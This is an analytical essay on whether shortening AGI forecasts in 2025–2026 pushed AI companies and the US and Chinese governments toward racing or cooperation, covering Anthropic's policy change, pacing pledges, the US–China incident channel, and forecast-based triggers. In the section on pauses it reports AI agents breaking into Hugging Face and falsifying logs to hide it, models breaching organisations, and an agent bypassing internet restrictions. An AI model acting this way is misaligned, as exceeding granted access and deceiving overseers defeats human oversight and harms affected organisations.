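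Transformer's article names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder of groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI. Coefficient Giving is also the magazine's main funder, which the article discloses. The article's author also wrote a longer paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so several of the best-known critiques share authors and aren't fully independent.

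### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", an essay arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize AGI's importance and said "the free world's very survival is at stake". He called for America to spend about a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. Readers who believed him had reasons to invest and to race.

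The clearest documented effect on investors is the money they entrusted to Aschenbrenner's own hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Transformer put its assets at more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. But the fund is very small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres, and buying existing shares doesn't by itself build anything. The fund may matter most to the argument because Aschenbrenner now profits if other people come to share his expectations, although he could also hold them sincerely.

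His influence on officials is harder to establish. Transformer reports that belief in short timelines, a sudden takeoff and lasting dominance for the winner became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that this belief shaped efforts to restrict China's access to chips. But the first broad chip controls came in October 2022, so an essay from 2024 can't have caused them and is better evidence that the idea was already spreading.

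Vandenbroeck recounts two later events that fit Aschenbrenner's message. In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that AGI was one to three years away according to "the latest prediction", and that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Neither statement, as Vandenbroeck reports it, mentions Aschenbrenner. Both could have happened without him, since heads of AI companies were also predicting AGI within a few years.

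### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described a similar timeline but was meant to teach a different lesson. In one ending, the United States and China race, and AI destroys humanity. In the other, developers slow down and things go much better.

The scenario reached the White House. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that Vice President JD Vance said he had read it and was worried. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays the Guardian, says only that he appeared to refer to it in an interview about the arms race with China. Neither article reports any further effect or connects the scenario to a policy.

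Other officials were unconvinced. Transformer quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. According to Sanger and Volz, Trump said he was not, but that America would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win.

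On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess there is about a 50% chance of AI companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The testimony shows that he has access to lawmakers, which could lead to either restraint or racing. A senator who accepts his estimate might want to stop the companies, or to make sure that America finishes first.

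Some critics think the scenario shouldn't have had this much influence. According to Antena 3, Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero and says the scenario's calculations look precise but contain dubious assumptions. He argues that stories of an AI paradise and an AI apocalypse both help companies and defence contractors sell products and policies. His near-certainty is hard to defend when forecasters disagree so widely, and a company's interest in a forecast doesn't make it false. But his account of the incentives explains how a warning can end up supporting a race, since a contractor can cite the scenario's claim that AI will be decisive and ignore its warning that racing leads to extinction.

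In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, invited critics to write alternatives, and planned to give prizes for the best ones. They also hoped to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". This hope can conflict with the goal of accuracy, because the scenario would be more useful but less accurate if it persuaded governments to slow down.

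In July 2026 the group separated the two aims by presenting its second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation instead of a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of the first scenario, says that the plan depends on regulating AI jointly with China. Kokotajlo described another part of the plan in an interview with Lawfare, in which the two countries become much more open about their research so that neither feels forced to race.

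Unlike "Situational Awareness," the second scenario gives readers who believe in short timelines an alternative to racing. They may still reject that alternative while accepting the forecast date. According to tportal, Kokotajlo expects a US president to panic about AI one day and hopes that ideas such as Plan A will be familiar by then. But Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar build-out will be familiar too, and a president who thinks China won't cooperate may prefer it.

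## Have shorter forecasts led developers and governments to race or to cooperate?

Many AGI forecasts grew shorter during 2026, as rivals began to talk more about restraint. The heads of competing AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself, and the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI. Yet hardly anyone slowed down for long. Shorter forecasts may partly explain how companies and governments behaved, but they were also reacting to what new models could do, to accidents and to their competitors.

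### Anthropic gives up a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The new rule resembles the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that, when bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The old promise made sense only for a company that would rather stop than win a dangerous race. According to Roussel and colleagues' model, few competitors would prefer to stop, because a competitor evenly matched with its rival must fear a catastrophe far more to pause alone than to pause together with that rival.

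Competition explains this change better than a forecast. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later at the end of 2025 and didn't move earlier again until April. People at Anthropic may have had shorter forecasts of their own, but the condition they added is about the company's rivals, not a date.

### "An extra year or two"

By the summer the mood had changed. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted to gain "an extra year or two" and wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally.

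Of all the steps companies took in 2026, this essay is the one that a short timeline explains best, because an extra year is worth most to someone who expects to have very few. But a short timeline also means asking companies to slow down much more to gain that year. If AGI would arrive in 18 months at full speed, developers would have to average 60% of full speed to delay it by one year and 43% to delay it by two. If it were ten years away at full speed, they would have to average 91% or 83%.

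Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, the only one of the three proposals that Anthropic had promised to adopt on its own.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem, without coordinating with others.

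The more competitors there are, the harder it is to be confident that none of them will race. Suppose five companies are racing, and each should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that all the others will, the same threshold as in the earlier example with two countries. If the companies decide independently, one that is 90% confident about each of its four rivals is only 66% confident about all of them. It would need to be about 95% confident about each to reach 80%. If it thinks one rival has a 50% chance of racing, it can't reach 80% however much it trusts the other three.

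Public agreement between Amodei and Altman still has some value, because they and everyone else now know that both have said they want to slow down. But Baliga and Sjöström's warning applies here too. A company that plans to race also wants its rivals to hold back, so it has good reason to endorse pacing in general terms. Commercial interest could explain both support for pacing and opposition to it, since pacing would help the leading companies stay ahead and a company trying to catch up would have a reason to refuse.

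The pledge on evaluators is stronger evidence of intent, since it requires a company to give up some secrecy. It was also the easiest commitment to make, because METR's researchers had already been working at Anthropic for a month when Amodei published his essay, and giving them access didn't require the company to slow any training.

### Did the work slow down?

The results show little sign that either company has begun to slow down enough to gain an extra year. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up, and OpenAI's agents kept getting better at the company's research tasks until at least October. This evidence can't show how fast either company would have gone if nobody had called for pacing, and a decision taken in September might take months to affect the results.

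Companies that stopped work had usually done so after something went wrong. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

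In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

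None of these decisions required a forecast or a rival's consent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company gains by slowing down alone once the danger is high enough. An agent that breaks out of a test could convince managers that the danger is that high. Managers might equally have slowed down because they feared lawsuits, regulators or lost customers.

Pauses to fix a fault tend to be short. OpenAI could restart work once it thought it had fixed the fault, but someone who wants more time before superintelligence would still want it after that. A two-week pause is about 4% of the year that Amodei asked for, and about a tenth of one doubling of the time horizon if the doubling time is 131 days. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition still concerned only OpenAI's own safeguards, and the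 company did not promise to match anyone else's pace.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

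A company could adopt all of the accord's measures while working at full speed. The measures might make a disaster less likely, which would be useful whenever AGI arrives. But they don't require any company to give up a lead, and that is the hard part of coordination. If companies ever agreed on a pace, external auditors could help check that they kept to it.

A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was reasoning like a player for whom the prize outweighs the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a player races at any date as long as racing is also beneficial during the wait.

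### When only one side feared runaway AI

The American and Chinese governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, in Woodside, California. Xi Jinping seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, and the two governments agreed to send delegations to Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended the Swiss talks told the Los Angeles Times that the large American team arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

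Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also says they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was coming and would change everything. Both could be true, and they would reinforce each other. A Chinese official who thought AGI was remote would find it hard to see a request to slow down because of it as anything but a way to hold China back.

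These accounts come from the American side. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claimed. He argues that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose a different strategy. Money is also scarcer in China, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who noted in the same article that investors valued OpenAI at close to $800 billion in May 2026, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public. If Remler is right, China has been holding back because it has to, and better access to chips could end that restraint even if Beijing's expectations stayed the same.

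Sheehan also says that short timelines in Washington can create suspicion. He says people there are so sure of AGI's importance that they can't believe China isn't pursuing it, and they wonder whether China's focus on applications conceals "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". This resembles Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a small chance that the rival is aggressive can be enough to start a race. An official less convinced of AGI's importance would also think a hidden programme less likely.

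Despite their disagreement about runaway AI, the United States and China agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The two governments could agree to this without agreeing on whether or when AGI would arrive. Each side also gave up very little, because keeping AI out of launch decisions doesn't slow down anyone's research.

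He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them much more laissez-faire and not particularly interested. During 2025 the administration described AI as a race for global dominance. Short timelines can't fully explain this view, because the same administration employed Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. A government can want to win without expecting AGI if it expects ordinary economic and military benefits from better AI.

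Others in Washington did base their reasoning on AGI. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw the race as winner-takes-all and concluded that America had to speed up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large advantage for the winner makes mutual restraint harder in the same way. But someone could believe that the winner takes all whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045.

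### A model that frightened both governments

By the time Mehta spoke, the administration was already reconsidering. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that people across the industry and the government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into banks, hospitals and government databases. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication like those it had with China in other fields.

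Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the lead American official on the subject, and Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* links his concern to threats to Fedwire, the system banks use to send each other money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, and private alternatives don't have the capacity to replace it. If an AI system could take it offline, the American economy would be in trouble at once. That is a reason to worry about a model that exists now, no matter how far away AGI is.

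The measures that followed also look more like a response to a demonstrated capability than to a forecast. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new advanced model, and it sought a channel through which Washington and Beijing could warn each other about dangerous incidents. Someone who expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably have considered such a channel inadequate, although they might have accepted it as the most that Beijing would agree to.

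Still, the effects of a new capability and of a forecast are hard to separate entirely. Kokotajlo brought his dates forward in April partly because of strong new models, and an official startled by Mythos might well have started to think AGI was closer too.

The model also showed China how far behind it was. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training cheaper ones on their outputs, though it didn't accuse Beijing of endorsing this. So Mythos gave each government a reason to fear the technology and a reason to fear or distrust the other. Theoretical models in which each side learns only how dangerous AI is, or only how capable its rival is, include just one of these effects.

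### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, and Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue at these talks, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing evidently did not count the talks in Switzerland, or was counting only those held under the trade arrangement. After the summit, Beijing called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

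The White House was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the channel, both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He thought a likely trigger for a notification was an AI agent getting into websites without permission, as agents had done at Hugging Face and at a government health data portal in Australia. Kyle Chan of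 Brookings suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

Such a channel is useful whether or not governments show restraint. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, that the mistake would do each country 100 units of harm, and that a channel would reduce the chance to 1%. The channel would then spare each country an expected 3 units of harm a year, whether or not it is racing and whenever AGI arrives. Two governments determined to beat each other would still want it, just as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a hotline while they were building missiles. The agreement is therefore real cooperation, but it isn't evidence that either side has become more willing to slow down.

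Fear of a larger disaster did play some part. Ten days before Xi arrived, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about possible catastrophic risks to humanity. People usually associate such risks with future systems, so forecasts may have helped put AI on the agenda, even though the leaders then settled on measures for present systems.

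Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might be close to the most that relations between America and China would allow. He said America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up. This makes a pause difficult, because America would risk losing its lead and China would give up what it sees as a chance to win.

### What happened in November

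The next round of the dialogue was due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he called a way to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Much of the speech concerned trade, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) shows, drawing on the text the Treasury released. METR had published its report on Anthropic five days before the speech, and many forecasters were moving their dates earlier. According to The Straits Times, Bessent based his case for the dialogue on growing risks and the duties of leading nations, not on a deadline.

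Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which they had been renting in data centres abroad. The Treasury, which is in charge of the dialogue, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

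Chip controls differ from racing in the formal models because they slow the rival without changing the leader's speed. In principle they could make restraint easier, because on Armstrong and colleagues' account a longer lead would give American companies more room to be careful. But the US government has announced no plan to use the lead to improve safety, and to Beijing the controls look like an attempt to win the race. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

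Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, the American delegates had described China's attitude as dismissive. Beijing may have become more worried, perhaps because of Mythos and the summer's incidents. But Xi's words are also compatible with a bargaining motive, because the country that is behind has most to gain if both slow down to talk. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations in which Beijing said it was behind and won concessions.

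The main result was the understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to cover a drone choosing a target. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not cover that choice. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work.

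Even a vague rule like this requires more than the nuclear one did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can, and involving a person takes time. The rule still doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place. Experts had expected a round at or around the Shenzhen summit, but reports from the summit describe a conversation between the two leaders and mention no separate session of officials on AI. On trade, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow soon. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told the newspaper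 that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips.

Trump himself spoke both for and against AI regulation that week. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. At the summit he also said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He could consistently want rules at home and none from abroad, but a Chinese official could have learned little from these remarks about whether Washington would ever slow down.

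### Did conduct follow the forecasts?

If short timelines cause racing, rivals should have raced harder when forecasts moved earlier and eased off when they moved later. Kokotajlo's published dates give a rough guide to when forecasts moved. Most are medians for an automated coder, but the last entry is his group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Period | Forecast | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
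| 2025 | Moved later, from 2028 to late 2029 | Washington turned from talks to winning the race |
| February 2026 | Still late 2029 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| April–May 2026 | Mid-2028 | Washington and Beijing discussed an emergency channel |
| August–September 2026 | November 2027 | OpenAI paused some training; Amodei called for pacing; the two governments agreed on a dialogue |
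| November 2026 | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows down | Washington tightened chip controls; the leaders agreed on human control of military decisions |

Rivals cooperated least while forecast dates were moving later, and most of the cooperation came after the dates had moved earlier. This fits the lower right of the table of cases from Abraham and colleagues' model, where racing is advantageous during the wait and restraint is worthwhile only when the danger is near and serious.

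This evidence is unreliable because there are only five periods, and one forecaster's dates may bear little relation to what Trump, Xi or Altman expected. More importantly, the cooperation also followed Mythos and the break-ins, which would have alarmed people whatever the forecasts were. The terms rivals agreed to are also more revealing than the timing. They accepted measures against accidents and misunderstandings, which someone frightened by an incident would want. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 would most want a slower pace, and nobody has agreed to that.

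An experiment could separate these causes. Of those described above, Fernández Domingos and Han's comes closest, but every pair of players in it faced the same chance of the race ending after each round. Its results therefore can't show whether players who expected the race to end sooner would have been more careful or less careful.

November 2026 offers a crude test, because METR's report moved forecasts sharply without a new public model or a new accident. The report had little visible effect on the two governments. The exchange of testing methods and the alert channel that Bessent promoted on 10 November were already in preparation, the chip rule continued an existing policy, and Trump kept opposing limits. Positions shifted more among Americans outside the administration. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving",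 arguing that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to stay in control. Its emphasis differed from Zuckerberg's two months earlier. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay, called for an urgent pause and said that it "can't wait until 2027".

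## How should strategy use forecasts that keep changing?

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026, once towards later dates and three times towards earlier ones. A government that rewrote its plans after every revision would have finished little, but ignoring all the revisions could mean preparing for the wrong decade. Planners need to know which revisions would change their best decision. That decision often depends less on the headline date than on how likely AGI is in a few particular years.

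### The years a decision depends on

Suppose two governments would need three years to build a system for verifying a pause. A forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within three years, 20% in the fourth or fifth year, and 40% after that. If the governments start now, the system has a 60% chance of being ready before AGI arrives. Waiting two years to start lowers that chance to 40%.

New evidence then shortens the forecast to 60%, 20% and 20%. If arrival is equally likely at any point within each period, the median drops from four years to two and a half. The system is now ready in time in 40% of cases if the governments start at once and 20% if they wait. Waiting still lowers the chance of being ready by 20 percentage points. It matters only if AGI arrives in the fourth or fifth year, when a system begun now would be working and a delayed one would not, and the new evidence did not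 change the probability of that.

Forecasts with the same median can also call for different decisions:

| Chance of arrival in years 1–3 / 4–5 / later | Median | Ready in time if begun now | Ready in time if begun in two years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 4 years | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.5 years | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 49 / 2 / 49 | 4 years | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
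| 10 / 80 / 10 | 4 years | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

A shorter forecast may still change what the governments should build. Suppose they can afford either the full system or a cruder one, but not both, and the crude system would take one year to build and catch cheating only half the time. Under the original forecast, the full system succeeds in 60% of cases and the crude one in 43%. Under the shorter forecast, both succeed in 40%. If the chance of arrival within three years rose to 80%, the full system would succeed in only 20% of cases and the crude one in 37%.

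The governments should therefore choose the simpler design once the chance of arrival within three years passes 60%. A revision from 57% to 63% would change which design they should choose, but a larger one from 40% to 55% would not. They can work out this threshold before the next forecast appears.

The one advantage of waiting is that everyone will know more in two years. But governments that wait can't recover the lost time, while those that start now can still cancel the project if later forecasts make it pointless.

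### What the next revision should look like

If a forecaster already expects to shorten her timeline next quarter, she should shorten it today. Her possible revisions, each weighted by its probability, should therefore average zero.

A forecaster can expect no change in her forecast on average and still think a fall is more likely than a rise. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a study of an AI company is about to appear. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the study will show rapid automation, in which case she will raise her forecast to 70%. Otherwise she will lower it to 30%. Her most likely revision is a fall of 10 points, but the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 40%.

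The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving every year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI moves it a year later. Such a delay doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster made a mistake. A long drift towards earlier dates is more suspicious, because the passing of time without AGI can only push the median later. Kokotajlo's three moves in 2026 are too few to prove much, but if the drift continued through several more revisions, his readers would have reason to expect AGI sooner than he did.

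The AI Futures Project hasn't always erred in the same direction. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. When the forecast shortened again in April, the group introduced the update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Even its most aggressive forecast had given the speed-up that surprised it in November less than a 4% chance. A sound forecaster should see a surprise like that about once in 25 tries.

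Forecasts can also move too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of her later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a forecaster who starts at 40%, that average is 0.24. Each 30-point change adds 0.09, so moving from 40% to 70%, back to 40% and up to 70% again gives a total of 0.27 before the answer is known. Luck could explain one such case, but a forecaster who does this regularly is overreacting to news, and planners should respond only partly to each of her changes.

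Governments shouldn't delay a decision just to see which way expert forecasts move next. An official who expects the next forecast to give a shorter timeline should plan on that timeline now.

### Dates and triggers

An agreement could set a date for its obligations to begin, such as a pause starting in January 2028. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but it may turn out to be years too early or a few months too late. The alternative is a trigger, an observable event or measured threshold that sets off a step the parties agreed on in advance. A trigger's timing depends on how the technology actually develops, so a new forecast doesn't make it obsolete.

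A trigger still has to be set low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose two governments want to act before AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. They need twelve months to carry out the response, plus three months to measure the models and publish the result, about as long as METR's project at Anthropic took. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the trigger can be as high as 180 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the trigger has to be below about 57 hours. A trigger of one working month, or 160 hours, would leave just enough time at the slower rate but would come more than four months too late at the faster one. Planners who use a trigger can stop guessing the date of AGI, but they still have to forecast how fast AI will improve over the following year or so.

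AI companies have used triggers in their own safety policies since 2023. Holden Karnofsky called them "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can do some dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain protections in place. People who disagree by decades about when a model will have that ability can accept the same commitment, because it doesn't require the protections until a model has the ability.

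People can still disagree about whether a trigger has been met, as happened recently with the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz recounts that Cotra, after reading METR's report and the policy, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. In its formal review, METR said only that the company might have crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter, partly because of Anthropic's redactions.

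Even when everyone agrees that a trigger has been met, developers are bound only to the action their commitment specifies. The essay *2027*, by the blogger The Random Archivist, says that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026 but still released it. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't require a halt.

Some recent proposals for slowing AI development don't specify what should trigger a slowdown. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also argued for coordinating to slow down "as needed". Rivals could endorse both statements but never agree that a slowdown was needed.

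In November OpenAI proposed a more exact way to measure pace, using the perplexity of models after pretraining. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its own models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Companies could agree, for example, to limit how much the figure falls each year.

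Perplexity is easy to calculate and doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. But the companies would have to test on the same text, which none of their models had seen, and adjust for differences in how the models break words into pieces. A more serious problem is that the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics comes after pretraining. A company could keep to the limit on perplexity while speeding up its reinforcement learning.

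### OpenAI's two-year clause

The best-known AI trigger depends on a forecast. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a responsible rival and help it instead, typically if the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

For years this seemed remote. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is easier to achieve than beating top experts at virtually everything. Lifland and colleagues now give the harder milestone a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028. Their forecast implies that somebody is quite likely to build the Charter's AGI within two years.

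The clause might still never apply. Suppose there are four equally matched companies, including OpenAI, and it is nearly certain that one of them will build AGI within two years. If "success" means building it first, each has about a 25% chance, so no rival reaches the threshold. If it means building AGI at all, the three rivals might all pass 50% at the same time, and OpenAI would have promised to assist each of them. The estimate could also fall after the clause has applied. If OpenAI joined a rival at 52% and a disappointing model then cut the estimate to 45%, the Charter has no rule for whether OpenAI should start competing again.

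A trigger based on a forecast also gives people a reason to skew the forecast. If OpenAI's staff judged a rival's odds, they would know that an estimate of 51% rather than 49% would mean OpenAI had to stop competing. A threshold based on a measurement creates the same incentive, but outsiders can at least repeat the measurement.

The promise's current status is unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the company's restructuring, lists it as having survived with the rest of the Charter, though it would have lapsed by default under an earlier version of the restructuring plan. But OpenAI (2026) says in its public policy agenda that five newer principles guide its work. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, these put far less emphasis on AGI and don't include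 stepping aside for a rival. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to count on it.

### Grades instead of a red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposes replacing the single threshold with a scale. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, citing the South China Morning Post, that Liu made the proposal just after the September summit between Trump and Xi. Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, so he would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes.

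This would require the two countries to agree on how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training. They wouldn't have to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu wants the arrangement to survive even if competition gets worse. He thinks American companies should lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed.

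An invented example shows why a sliding scale might be easier to keep to than a red line. Suppose both countries use an index of dangerous capability. Under a red line at 100, developers continue at full speed at 99 and stop completely at 101, so a two-point disagreement about measurement can decide whether they stop, and each side has a strong reason to make its models score 99. Suppose instead that developers slow down by 2.5% of full speed for each point above 80, until they stop at 120. The same disagreement then affects only 5% of full speed. Developers also begin to slow down before the danger is acute, while a mistake by either side would still do little harm.

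But small steps make small violations tempting. A government may hesitate to accuse its rival over a 5% difference, and many such differences could add up to a race. Everybody notices when a country crosses a bright line. Liu's scheme still needs one such line, the point at which training stops.

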